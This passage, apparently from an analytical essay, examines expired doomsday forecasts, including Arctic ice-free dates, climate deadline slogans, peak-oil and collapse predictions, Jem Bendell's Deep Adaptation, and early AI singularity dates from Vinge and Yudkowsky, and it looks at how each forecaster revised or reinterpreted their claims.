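The published record is more mixed than Schmidt remembers. The Guardian (2008) presented Mark Serreze of the National Snow and Ice Data Center as a supporter of Maslowski's warning, although the words it quoted were about the speed of the melting and did not endorse a date. By December 2013 Serreze called an ice-free summer by 2016 "extremely unlikely", but he still thought the ice might go as early as 2030. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist at Exeter who expected regular ice-free summers in the 2030s, told the SGR Newsletter (2013) that he would not rule out Wadhams being right. *When will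 the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (2013) listed three approaches in the scientific literature, one of which, volume extrapolation, gave a date of roughly 2020 or earlier.

Keith Woollard, a reader of Schmidt's article, objected that RealClimate should have challenged the forecast when Gore quoted it, instead of explaining it away two decades later. He considers failed predictions the greatest obstacle to public support for cutting emissions. Fabius Maximus goes further and describes other climate scientists' silence as complicity.

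Schmidt had already answered in the article that scientists cannot stop a colleague from talking to journalists or politicians, and would not want that power. He says they could express their doubts and produce better assessments, and that they did both. He adds that people looking for a joke about Gore would have ignored any correction.

Woollard's complaint is reasonable for the period when the forecast was spreading fastest. The doubts Schmidt remembers from the early years came up mostly at scientific workshops, where the public could not hear them, and the rebuttal on RealClimate appeared more than four years after Gore's speech. Schmidt is right, however, that nobody could have silenced Maslowski or Wadhams, and the sceptics did publish their case before 2015.

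### When the first ice-free September may come

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that the Arctic would likely (a chance of at least two in three) be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050, under every emissions scenario it considered. Some specialists expect this sooner. In 2012 Ted Scambos of the National Snow and Ice Data Center predicted 2030, plus or minus a decade, so his range runs until 2040.

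Natural variability alone spreads the possible dates for the first ice-free summer over about 20 years, according to research by Alexandra Jahn and colleagues that Climate Lab Book describes. Even with a perfect climate model and the right emissions, a forecaster could not predict the date much more precisely. Maslowski's prediction had a margin of three years either way.

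## How many climate doom dates have expired, and what became of the "years left" deadlines?

Many people besides Maslowski and Wadhams have named a date for a climate catastrophe and then seen it pass. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the only systematic count. It reviewed 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, the oldest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed without the predicted catastrophe.

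### What the count includes

The 11 predictions from before 2000 looked 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones looked 21 years ahead. The university's announcement of the paper, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), describes the apocalypse as "always about 20 years out." This is true of the averages but probably not of the typical prediction. At least 37 of the 48 expired dates must come from the later predictions, and none of those 37 can have been much more than 20 years ahead. If they averaged ten years, the other 31 later predictions must have averaged 34. Many of the dates predicted after 2000 were therefore quite close.

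About 43% of the predictions didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of theirs, and other people in fewer than half. Rode and Fischbeck also found that predictions without any stated uncertainty tended to have more online search results. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science, so scientists get less coverage because they hedge. Fame could also explain some of the pattern, because the list includes public figures such as Prince Charles, who get more coverage than scientists however they word a warning.

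Prince Charles's warnings are also a reason to doubt the figure of 48 failures. He repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and when a date expired he set another. These were conditional deadlines, which do not fail just because the date passes, yet Fischbeck says that all the expired forecasts were wrong. The 48 expired dates are therefore an upper limit on the number of failed forecasts in the collection, and finding the true number would require separating the unconditional forecasts from the conditional ones. The 79 predictions also do not represent 79 separate forecasters, since Rode and Fischbeck describe both Prince Charles and the biologist Paul Ehrlich as serial offenders.

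### Paul Ehrlich's famines

In 1968 Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford University, made his most famous forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Jesse Reynolds, an environmental-policy researcher, quotes the sentence in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). The forecast was unconditional, so Ehrlich could not later say that action had prevented the famine.

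There were famines in the 1970s, but none on that scale. World population has more than doubled since 1968, while agricultural efficiency has tripled, according to Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). Around 1970 Ehrlich also said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", and he described some of his predictions of environmental collapse as nearly certain, so he could not excuse their failure by saying that an unlikely outcome had happened.

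According to Pessimists Archive, a hostile source, Ehrlich still believed at 90 that his only mistake was to put the wrong dates on his predictions. It does not quote him on the point. If it is accurate, he was using one of the defences that Tetlock heard from political experts, that only the timing was off. Stewart Brand, a former supporter, has asked how many years must pass without the world ending before someone concludes that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong. Ehrlich's defence does not answer that question, because a famine predicted without a date could always still happen.

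### One hundred months

Climate campaigners have mostly preferred to say how much time is left to act. On 1 August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a 100-month countdown to 1 December 2016. Its technical note, *One Hundred Months* (2008), claimed that after that date people would be "no longer likely" to avert potentially irreversible climate change.

Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains the calculation. In 2006 scientists estimated that the world was unlikely to hold warming to 2 °C once greenhouse gases passed the equivalent of 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The campaigners started from the 2007 level, assumed that emissions would grow by 3.3% a year, and calculated when the level would reach 400. They also added only 19 parts per million by 2100 for feedbacks, the lowest estimate from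 11 studies, which ranged up to 200.

"Likely" here had the IPCC's technical meaning, a chance of 66 to 90%. The claim was that the chance of keeping warming below 2 °C would fall under about two in three at the end of 2016, a change nobody could have observed on the day.

The campaign used much stronger wording in public. It warned on its website that when the clock stopped "we could be beyond our climate's tipping point". Andrew Simms, who had worked out the figure with a colleague, compared himself in the *Guardian* to a man shouting "fire" in a theatre. He wrote that in 100 months the world could reach "a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change", according to an excerpt in Resilience's *Climate & Environment* (2008). At the halfway mark, 50 politicians and campaigners signed an open letter predicting that humanity would push the earth past a critical threshold in another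 50 months. One signatory, Joe Smith of the Open University, said he didn't think the science allowed anyone to put a number on when that would happen.

With a year to go, Simms wrote that he had never meant a countdown to an explosion and that everyone would still be here in 12 months. The column, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics reposted as *Paris talks make the climate clock tick loudly*, repeats the 66–90% definition and complains of mischievous misrepresentation. He was right about the technical note, but the tipping point that journalists reported was in his own article and on the campaign's website.

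When the deadline expired, the geographer Mike Hulme wrote in *Deadline-ism* (2016) that the climate had certainly not passed a tipping point that week. He also denied that staying below 2 °C had gone from likely to unlikely at the deadline. Simms asked a number of climate scientists whether the world was still likely to stay below 2 °C. Early in 2017, he reported in *A cat in hell's chance* that none of them thought so, though two said it remained possible.

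This supports the technical claim but not its date. One of the scientists, Kevin Anderson, thought the world had given up a likely chance of 2 °C "many years ago". If he was right, that chance was gone long before the countdown ended. Simms did not mention the tipping point he had warned of in 2008, and restated only the weaker claim. This would be a plain case of reinterpretation if the weaker claim had not been in writing from the start.

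### Three years

In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the United Nations, published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature* with several prominent co-authors and more than 60 other signatories. Governments had promised in the agreement to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Figueres and her co-authors wrote that these goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017) set the same deadline that month in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020*.

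The essay also listed things the world should have achieved by 2020, many of them with numbers. Three years later, Reynolds looked up the latest figures he could find:

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No approvals of new coal plants after 2020, and existing ones being retired | 68 gigawatts of new coal capacity added in 2019 |
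| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% of buildings renovated to any standard |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

Reynolds concluded that the world had met none of the specific targets and was not on track for any. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because of the pandemic. By mid-June they had recovered to 5% below the 2019 average, and he expected them to recover fully within a year or two, which they did. He also thought the essay's deadline would probably be extended.

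### Twelve years

The IPCC reported in October 2018 that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan "12 years" to this range, which runs from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The *Guardian* announced "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", and the president of the UN General Assembly soon repeated the number.

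Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, went through the arithmetic in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). On the best estimates, the planet had warmed by just over 1 °C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2 °C a decade, so it would reach 1.5 °C around 2040. But the uncertainties allowed for 1.2 °C so far and 0.25 °C a decade. In that case the time left was

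$$\frac{1.5 - 1.2}{0.025} = 12 \text{ years}.$$

Twelve years was therefore an early but plausible estimate of when the world would reach a particular temperature, not of when a catastrophe would happen. Allen asked people to stop saying that "something globally bad" would happen in 2030.

Other people took the slogan to mean that there were 12 years left to act. This reading comes from a different part of the report, where emissions fall to about half their 2018 level by 2030 in scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Allen thought this version was misleading too, because emissions can only halve in 12 years if the cuts start at once. He said each year of delay would add another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for today's teenagers to clean up, but denied that missing the target would mean the battle was lost.

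The year 2030 has not arrived, but the UN has already given up on the 1.5 °C target behind the slogan. Its environment programme declared in September 2026 that the world had failed to meet the limit, according to Stefan Anderson's *World Has No Realistic Path To Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (2026). A month later, Anderson's *Global Emissions Must Nearly Halve Within A Decade* (2026) reported that emissions must nearly halve within a decade to keep a chance of holding peak warming to 1.8 °C, and Euronews' *'Pull out all the stops'* (2026) reported that they must fall by 18% in the next four years.

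Before promoting the new target, the UN openly admitted that the old one was lost, so this is a revision. Asayama and colleagues foresaw this move in 2019, when they wrote that policymakers could extend the deadline by letting temperatures temporarily overshoot the limit. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) now describes a "temporary breach" of 1.5 °C as inevitable.

The announcements support about half of what Figueres and her co-authors wrote in 2017. Emissions did not peak by 2020, and 1.5 °C is out of reach. But nobody can show that an earlier peak would have kept it within reach, since Allen thought that even the fastest possible cuts would barely have been enough. The other Paris goal, "well below 2 °C", looks difficult but still achievable if 1.8 °C is still possible.

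### Two years

Simon Stiell, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, gave a speech in London in April 2024 titled "Two Years to Save the World". According to the transcript published by Chatham House, the policy institute that hosted him, he began by admitting that some might find the title melodramatic. He said that in those two years every country had to submit a new climate plan to the UN, due by early 2025, and that the existing plans together would barely cut emissions by 2030. Governments also had to agree on a new finance deal at that year's summit in Baku, he said, because many poorer countries could not carry out strong plans without more money.

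Stiell's two-year deadline was a diplomatic timetable. He did not describe any physical change that would make April 2026 too late, and in the discussion after the speech he talked about how to use "the next six years". Borenstein and Keaten (2024) reported the speech for the Associated Press under the headline *Humanity has just 2 years 'to save the world'*. Stiell had used that phrase himself, and had said that the people with two years to save the world were "every person on this planet".

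Stiell's two-year deadline passed on 10 April 2026. Ten days later he opened a climate week in South Korea by talking about the war in the Middle East and the high cost of fossil fuels (Stiell, *Clean energy is the antidote to fossil fuel cost chaos*, 2026). In May he called 2026 "another crucial year in a crucial decade" in *COP31 must deliver outcomes that show climate multilateralism remains strong* (2026). In June he warned negotiators in Bonn that the world was running out of time, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN climate chief calls for faster action as Bonn climate talks begin* (2026). He spoke as urgently as he had in 2024 but no longer gave a number of years. He seems to have started quietly abandoning the deadline, although three occasions in two months are limited evidence, and he may have addressed it elsewhere.

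### What a countdown measures

Many climate countdowns rest on a simple division. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and they later expressed the danger as a limit on temperature. Scientists found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. This allowed them to turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total amount that people can still emit. If $B$ is the remaining budget and $E$ is emissions per year, the clock shows

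$$T = \frac{B}{E}.$$

In early 2017, Kevin Anderson put the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 2 °C at about 650 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy. The world was emitting 36 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would have lasted about 18 years at that rate.

But the budget lasts only those 18 years if nobody cuts emissions. If emissions had started falling immediately in a straight line to zero, they would have averaged half the starting rate, and the same budget would have covered a 36-year decline. If the world had waited nine years to start, half the budget would have been gone, and a straight-line decline to zero could have lasted only 18 years. Delay makes the job steadily harder, but there is no year after which cuts stop helping.

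This is the best argument against climate deadlines, because a countdown to zero suggests that there is such a year. Sir Brian Hoskins, one of the scientists Simms consulted, made the same point about temperature. He knew of no evidence that 1.9 °C of warming would be easy to cope with and 2.1 °C would be a disaster. Hulme compares deadlines to the dates that preachers set to hurry people into repentance, and says that it is never too late to act on the climate. Reynolds fears that supporters who take a missed deadline literally will see no reason to keep trying.

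Asayama and colleagues also object to deadlines on political grounds. Policymakers may look for ways to extend a deadline instead of cutting emissions, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the planet, which stops the warming quickly but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air for someone to remove later. Governments could also use a declared emergency as an excuse for authoritarian rule, and a focus on a single number can crowd out questions of justice. These are guesses, and Asayama and colleagues give no example of a government that has extended its deadline by geoengineering or seized new powers in this way.

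They concede that time means more to most people than degrees or tonnes of carbon. After the "12 years" headlines, school strikes spread around the world and the UK parliament declared a climate emergency. The slogan may not have caused all of that, but the campaigners used it. Smith doubted the 100 months figure but signed the campaign's halfway letter, and he defended the campaign on these grounds. He regarded any definition of dangerous climate change as a political act, and thought urgency belonged in politics once scientists had assessed the risk.

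Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, objected that Allen had ignored tipping points. If a certain amount of warming would start an irreversible release of methane from frozen ground, there is a point after which action comes too late. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't justify announcing a date, because nobody knows how much warming it would take.

Deadlines for a specific task are easier to defend than deadlines for "saving the world", which critics can't measure. Countries did owe the UN their plans by 2025, and because Figueres and her co-authors asked for 15% of new cars to be electric, Reynolds could show how far short the world had fallen.

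### Do missed dates cost trust?

Fischbeck compares the record of climate forecasts to the boy who cried wolf. After watching many of them fail, he says, he might be unwilling to take the next one seriously. Asayama and colleagues expect the same "cry-wolf" reaction. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) cites a *Scientific American* article that predicted sceptics would use the 12-year deadline against climate science if 2030 arrived without disaster.

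All of this is plausible, but it is an argument without measurements behind it. Rode and Fischbeck's search results show how visible a forecast was, but not whether anyone's trust fell when its date passed. Also, the same boy raises every false alarm in the fable, while climate dates come from princes, campaigners, diplomats and a few scientists, so a person who stops believing Prince Charles might still believe the IPCC.

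Opponents do use failed predictions to discredit other people's warnings, even on other subjects. Pessimists Archive uses Ehrlich's predictions of famine to discredit Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, and Worrall used old climate predictions against climate science in general. But these writers were already hostile, and their articles don't show that they persuaded anyone else.

The only relevant survey figure, however, shows strong public support for climate action. In his 2024 speech, Stiell cited a Gallup survey of 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89% wanted their governments to do more about climate change. Dozens of dates had expired by then, and they had clearly not destroyed that support. But the figure might have been higher without them, and people can want governments to act while distrusting the forecasters.

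Storm and tornado warnings would allow a cleaner test, because one weather service warns the same people many times and everyone knows within hours whether the storm came. Researchers can compare how people respond in places with many false alarms and places with few. Even a clear result might not apply to climate dates, because families spend an evening in the cellar after a false tornado warning, while most people who hear that the world has 12 years left do nothing differently that day.

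Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to make regular, short-term forecasts of many climate variables, each with its uncertainty, so that the public can learn how accurate a forecaster is before having to judge a prediction of catastrophe. Arctic specialists already do something like this with their joint forecast of the summer ice minimum, which contradicted Wadhams in 2016.

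## What happened to the dates set by the peak-oil and collapse movements?

Other forecasters expected industrial society to break down but many people to survive. American peak-oil writers predicted this in the 2000s, and writers in France and Britain made similar predictions in the 2010s, with climate change as a main cause.

### Peak oil and the shale boom

Output from an oil field rises as companies drill more wells, then falls as the pressure drops and the remaining oil becomes harder to reach. In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert applied this pattern to the whole United States and predicted that its production would peak by about 1970, which it did. Later writers did the same for the world. If $Q$ is all the oil extracted so far, $U$ the total that people will ever extract, and $r$ a growth rate, the usual curve is

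$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1-\frac{Q}{U}\right).$$

The left-hand side is production per year. It is highest when $Q$ is half of $U$, so a forecaster who knows $U$ can work out when production will peak.

Many peak-oil writers put $U$ at around 2,000 billion barrels, and the world had used roughly half of that by 2005. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, half-seriously named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the peak. In a 1998 article, the oil-industry veterans Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected production of conventional oil to start falling before 2010. Others set dates for the consequences. In 2000 the engineer Richard Duncan predicted that permanent blackouts would spread around the world from about 2012. McPherson also said that cities would go dark by that year.

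The weak point was $U$, which depends on prices and technology as well as geology. If the world uses 30 billion barrels a year, every 60 billion added to $U$ postpones the halfway point by a year. High prices in the 2000s made it profitable to process Canada's oil sands and to fracture shale and other dense rock for "tight oil". Output from the oil sands grew by 830,000 barrels a day between 2005 and 2012, more than Canada's total increase, according to Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*. Without oil sands and tight oil, the world would have produced less crude in 2012 than in 2005. The forecasters were therefore roughly right about conventional oil for those years, but their predictions of blackouts and collapse depended on the total supply of fuel, including fuel made from oil sands and tight oil.

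Few people foresaw how much US oil production would recover. *The death of peak oil*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, noted that Texas was still producing 1.4 million barrels a day less in 2012 than at its 1970 peak. The writer had not heard anyone suggest that the state would ever get close to that peak again. Texas passed it before the end of the decade, and the United States passed its own 1970 record in 2018.

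### The end of The Oil Drum

The Oil Drum, a website for detailed analysis of oil and energy, had been a centre of the movement since 2005. On 3 July 2013 it announced that it would become a static archive. Rembrandt (2013) explained on behalf of the board, in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum*, that the site was losing contributors and was expensive to run.

Opponents took the closure as an admission of defeat. SmartPlanet's *Peak oil isn't dead; it just smells that way* quotes Mark Mills, co-author of the book *The Bottomless Well*, as saying they could now say "I told you so". One of the site's early writers replied in *To Forbes* (2013) that the magazine's commentary on the closure was full of incorrect statements and false assumptions. People like him kept defending the theory in public, so the closure was not simply a quiet abandonment of it. The shale boom may well have driven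 contributors away, but the board's stated reasons don't show whether it did.

The American scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson estimated in *National Decline as the End of the World* (2013) that between 2005 and 2010, over 200,000 Americans came to expect industrial society to collapse soon. He surveyed and interviewed believers and attended a peak-oil conference in Denver in 2009, according to Energy Bulletin. His respondents tended to be educated, white, middle-aged men with liberal politics, and most had met fellow believers only online, according to a review on Resilience. His book *Peak Oil* (2015) describes how they prepared for society to break down.

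The survey drew on readers of two blogs, one by James Howard Kunstler, who wrote about the hardships he expected after the peak, and one by Kathy McMahon, known as the "Peak Shrink". It probably overrepresents the most worried. It also can't show how people's beliefs changed when the dates passed, because that would require surveying the same people before and after.

Schneider-Mayerson dates the end of the movement to 2011, two years before The Oil Drum closed and when the surge in American oil production was only beginning. If he is right, many people lost interest before shale had clearly proved the forecasts wrong. Their isolation may help explain this, since people who read about collapse alone at a computer could stop visiting the website, while Mrs. Shepard's followers were together in their shelters and could reassure one another.

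### Yves Cochet's timetable

In France, collapse became a subject of its own, *collapsologie*, which draws on research into energy, climate, food and finance to explain how societies might fail. *Prospective, catastrophe et collapsologie* (Theys, 2020) reports that six in ten French people said they believed a collapse of civilisation was possible. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister who led the think tank Institut Momentum, gave dates in *Les trente-trois prochaines années sur Terre* (2017), a column in the newspaper *Libération*. He wrote that collapse was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030.

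Cochet argued that humanity had pushed the planet past irreversible thresholds, and that the Earth now behaved like an automaton beyond human control. He predicted that energy and food shortages would combine with climate change to bring down the world economy. He thought people's faith in growth made collapse more certain, because only the collapse itself would shake that faith. He expected epidemics, famines and wars to leave about half of humanity alive by the 2040s. In the 2030s the survivors would live partly on what industrial civilisation had left behind, much as Europeans after the Black Death inherited the goods of the dead. Around 2050 they would begin a renaissance. He advised France to stop making cars at once and build millions of bicycles and sturdy horse-drawn carts while it still had the metal.

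The argument explains why Cochet expected trouble, but his dates do not follow from it. He did not calculate how quickly the thresholds would bring down governments or food supplies. He wrote the column to mark the 33rd anniversary of the French Greens and looked 33 years ahead, which partly explains why he chose 2050 as an endpoint.

Cochet had, however, defined the event unusually well. *L'effondrement, catabolique ou catastrophique* (Cochet, 2011) describes collapse as the process at the end of which services governed by law no longer meet most people's basic needs, which he listed as water, food, housing, clothing, energy, mobility and security. The 2020 pandemic came in the first year of his timetable, but neither it nor anything else had caused such a collapse by the end of 2025.

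His claim that collapse was possible from 2020 could not be proved wrong, because possible events often don't happen. His claim that it was probable in 2025 counts against him, though he can say that the less likely outcome occurred. His claim that it is certain around 2030 will be wrong if no collapse has happened by then or within the few years' leeway he allowed himself.

The claim of certainty also prevents the earlier dates from teaching him anything. Suppose "probable" meant a 60% chance of collapse by the end of 2025, and "certain" a 100% chance by the end of 2030. Once 2025 has passed safely, the chance of collapse by 2030 is

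$$\frac{1.00-0.60}{1-0.60} = 1.$$

By his own figures, Cochet was completely certain that the collapse would come by 2030, so he should still be certain after a quiet 2025. A forecaster could become less confident only if he had allowed some chance that it would not come by then.

### What Jem Bendell said about timing

In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, released *Deep Adaptation*, a paper that a management journal had declined to publish without major changes. In it he asked people in his field to reassess their work and lives in the face of "an inevitable near-term social collapse due to climate change" (Bendell, 2018). Readers downloaded the paper more than half a million times in a year, and it influenced the protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

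The paper gives no year for this collapse, and its remarks on timing are inconsistent. Bendell expected massive harm to agriculture "within the next twenty years" and called collapse "likely in our own lifetimes". He joked that he would have no career if collapse came within a decade. In his conclusion he wrote that recent research suggested societies would experience "disruptions to their basic functioning within less than ten years", including starvation and war, and that rich countries would not escape.

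A few weeks later, Bendell (2018) was more definite, writing in *Barriers to dialogue on deep adaptation* that collapse was "now inevitable within, probably, the next ten years". In the same essay, which the website Lowimpact.org republished, he said that ten years was "not my prediction" but a device to focus discussion (Bendell (2018), in *12 reasons why people refuse to address the idea that we're headed*). He explained that he used it so that people would not run out of the room to stock their bunkers, and added that they might have less than ten years. Although this disclaimer lets him deny it, a reader could reasonably take his date to be August 2028.

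In the same essay he wrote that people's normal means of income, sustenance and security would all disappear in "whatever society we are living in". The paper was more vivid, warning readers that their taps would run dry and that they would fear being killed before they starved.

### The critique and the second edition

On 14 July 2020, three members of the climate movement with scientific training published a detailed rebuttal to Bendell, *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020). They accepted that some form of societal collapse was plausible if governments failed to act, but denied that it was inevitable. They argued that his case rested largely on two claims about the Arctic.

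He had relied on Peter Wadhams for the first claim, that the Arctic would have an ice-free summer within a few years and that this would add 50% to the warming from carbon dioxide. That addition would be about 0.4 °C, but Nicholas and colleagues cited a review of the research that put the effect at about 0.15 °C. Wadhams's dates had also passed without an ice-free summer.

Bendell's second claim was that methane might be escaping from the Arctic seabed, and he cited measurements published on Arctic News, the blog that was the source of McPherson's 2026 date. The critics replied that Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits released 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels.

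Nicholas and colleagues also objected to Bendell's reasoning. He repeatedly described changes in the climate as "non-linear", meaning that they did not happen at a steady rate, and treated this as a sign that they were out of control. But a child's growth is non-linear too, and someone who extrapolated from the first months would greatly overestimate the child's adult height. Even runaway climate change would not by itself show that societies must collapse, and they found no argument in the paper connecting the two. Bendell had said elsewhere that climate science alone could not settle the matter. They agreed, but called this "a good hedge", because it protected his conclusion from anyone who refuted only his climate science.

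Thirteen days later, Bendell released a second edition, with a link to a file showing every change:

| Subject | First edition, 2018 | Second edition, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable collapse | Stated as a finding | "What I believe to be" inevitable; he says the paper does not prove it |
| Meaning of collapse | Not defined | An "uneven ending" of normal sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning |
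| Wadhams's 50% extra warming | Follows from an ice-free summer | Follows only when the Arctic is ice-free all year; some scientists expect less |
| Arctic News methane data | Cited | Removed |
| McPherson's extinction claim | Reported without criticism | Its author is "controversial"; Bendell does not currently agree |
| Disruption "within less than ten years" | Included | Included, unchanged |

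Most rows show real revisions. Bendell published the old and new wording side by side, and several changes weakened his own case. The last row is an exception, because the 2020 version kept the phrase "less than ten years" from 2018. The date by which a new reader would expect serious disruption therefore moved from 2028 to 2030.

Bendell has not accepted the critique as a whole. He counted 26 misrepresentations of his paper in the critique and complained that people were still using it to dismiss him (Bendell (2024), in *Staying Curious During Collapse*). A supporter argued in The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation good science?* that the criticisms were weak and that expecting collapse had led activists to do things they might not otherwise have done. Expecting collapse may have had that effect, but the effect is not evidence that collapse is coming.

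### "It had already begun"

By the end of 2020, Bendell described his conclusion as collapse "in most countries in my lifetime" (Bendell (2020), in *Beyond Climate War*), which allowed decades instead of ten years. He changed his position again after two more years of research with a multidisciplinary team. In Bendell (2023), in *Breaking Together*, the announcement of his book of that name, he said he was wrong in 2018 to call collapse inevitable because "it had already begun by then". The book dates the start to before 2016, according to Brave New Europe's *Breaking Together*.

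Bendell's evidence includes measures of quality of life, which he said in a launch speech had levelled off worldwide since 2016 and were falling in 90% of countries, with a consistent decline in the rich ones (Bendell (2023), in *Breaking Together for free and my launch speech*). He connects these trends to deeper damage in energy, food, the economy and the natural world, which climate change accelerates.

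Bendell defends the change as the result of better evidence. Writing on Resilience, he conceded one point to his critics, that he had not properly defined collapse or what would be collapsing. He said he had since learned that collapse is "a process, not an event", and he thought the word was reasonable because the changes so far appeared irreversible. The timing supports him, since he announced the change five years before August 2028, when no missed deadline had forced it. Historians also describe some collapses, including the fall of the western Roman Empire, as processes that took generations.

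Even so, the 2023 claim is mostly reinterpretation. Bendell admitted an error, but his correction implied that the original warning had been too mild. He also changed what he counted as collapse. In 2018 he told readers that they would lose their running water and go hungry, and in 2023 he offered declining quality of life as evidence that the collapse was under way. Declining quality of life can be an early stage of the collapse he first described, but it doesn't guarantee the later stages. The critics' remark about a hedge applies more strongly here, because a prediction of a process that is already under way and unevenly spread has no date by which it can be shown to have failed.

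Bendell's claim that the changes are irreversible could still be proved wrong. If quality of life recovered in most countries and stayed up for ten or twenty years, it would be hard to maintain that their collapse had begun before 2016. But Bendell would need to say in advance how large a recovery would count as disproof. He writes in *A Year of Deep Adaptation* that members of the groups formed around his paper need only agree that collapse is "either likely, inevitable or already unfolding", so he can move from one of these positions to another without losing them.

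### Why collapse is harder to disprove than extinction

In 2011, Harold Camping said that the event he had predicted had happened invisibly. McPherson could not say the same in November 2026, because he had predicted human extinction and was still alive.

Peak-oil predictions are harder to check than predictions of extinction but easier to check than predictions of collapse. Governments publish production figures, so anyone can see whether output has fallen, though believers can still argue about which kinds of oil should count. People who predicted collapse can point to a war, a failed harvest or a bad decade as its beginning.

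Cochet's list of basic needs leaves less room for this. In 2017 he also asked whether the Paris region would still have electricity in 2035, which anyone there will be able to check.

Vague predictions protect the forecaster but make it harder for followers to decide what to do. In the 2018 paper, Bendell suggested that responding properly to the climate might mean giving up a job or even a career. Someone who expects the taps to run dry within ten years has a strong reason to consider it, but someone who expects quality of life to decline gradually, perhaps for the rest of their life, has a much weaker one.

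## What dates did writers on AI catastrophe give before 2025, and what followed?

Early writers on superhuman AI disagreed about whether it would destroy humanity or save it, so a predicted date for its arrival was not always a prediction of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, at first hoped it would arrive in time to prevent a different catastrophe.

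### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge used "singularity" to mean a change as great as the rise of human life on Earth, not a number becoming infinite as in von Foerster's equation.

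He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He was also more confident because he thought there were several ways to reach superhuman intelligence.

Vinge's thirty-year prediction applied only to the ability to create superhuman intelligence. The end of the human era, which he also predicted, need not mean extinction. He asked whether people could guide events so as to survive, but he gave no probability that they would fail and no date for it.

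In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ran out in March 2023, with humans still in charge and no superintelligence built. Someone defending the forecast could reply that the "means" already existed, because computers were large enough. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range is still open.

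In 2007 he gave a talk called "What if the Singularity Does NOT Happen". He still expected it within the next few decades, according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about space exploration. Unlike most of the climate and collapse forecasters, he was willing to discuss being wrong long before his date arrived.

### Yudkowsky's dates, 1996 to 2001

*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a later version of an essay that Yudkowsky first published in 1996, when he was about 17. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, and asks what happens once AIs do the research. Two years after machines match humans, their speed doubles. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time in years is

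$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4.$$

Computing speed would then become infinite if physical limits did not prevent it. To estimate when the four years would start, Yudkowsky extended the trend from the computing speeds of the day to the year when machines would match the brain's raw processing power. He got 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, whose most ambitious form would be machines that build things atom by atom. In January 1999, aged 19, he posted *Re: Major Technologies* to a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He argued that a country could develop nanoweapons with less warning than nuclear ones and gain more by striking first, so deterrence would fail. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before the new weapons were ready. He thought humanity's main hope was "a quick kill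 via AI".

In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less." His message survives because den Otter (1999) replied to it line by line in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky's most realistic dates were 2020 for a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it surpasses humans, and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology. At best, his own AI project might succeed in 2006, but the war might come as early as 2003. On his realistic dates, the AI would arrive at least five years too late to rescue humanity from the war.

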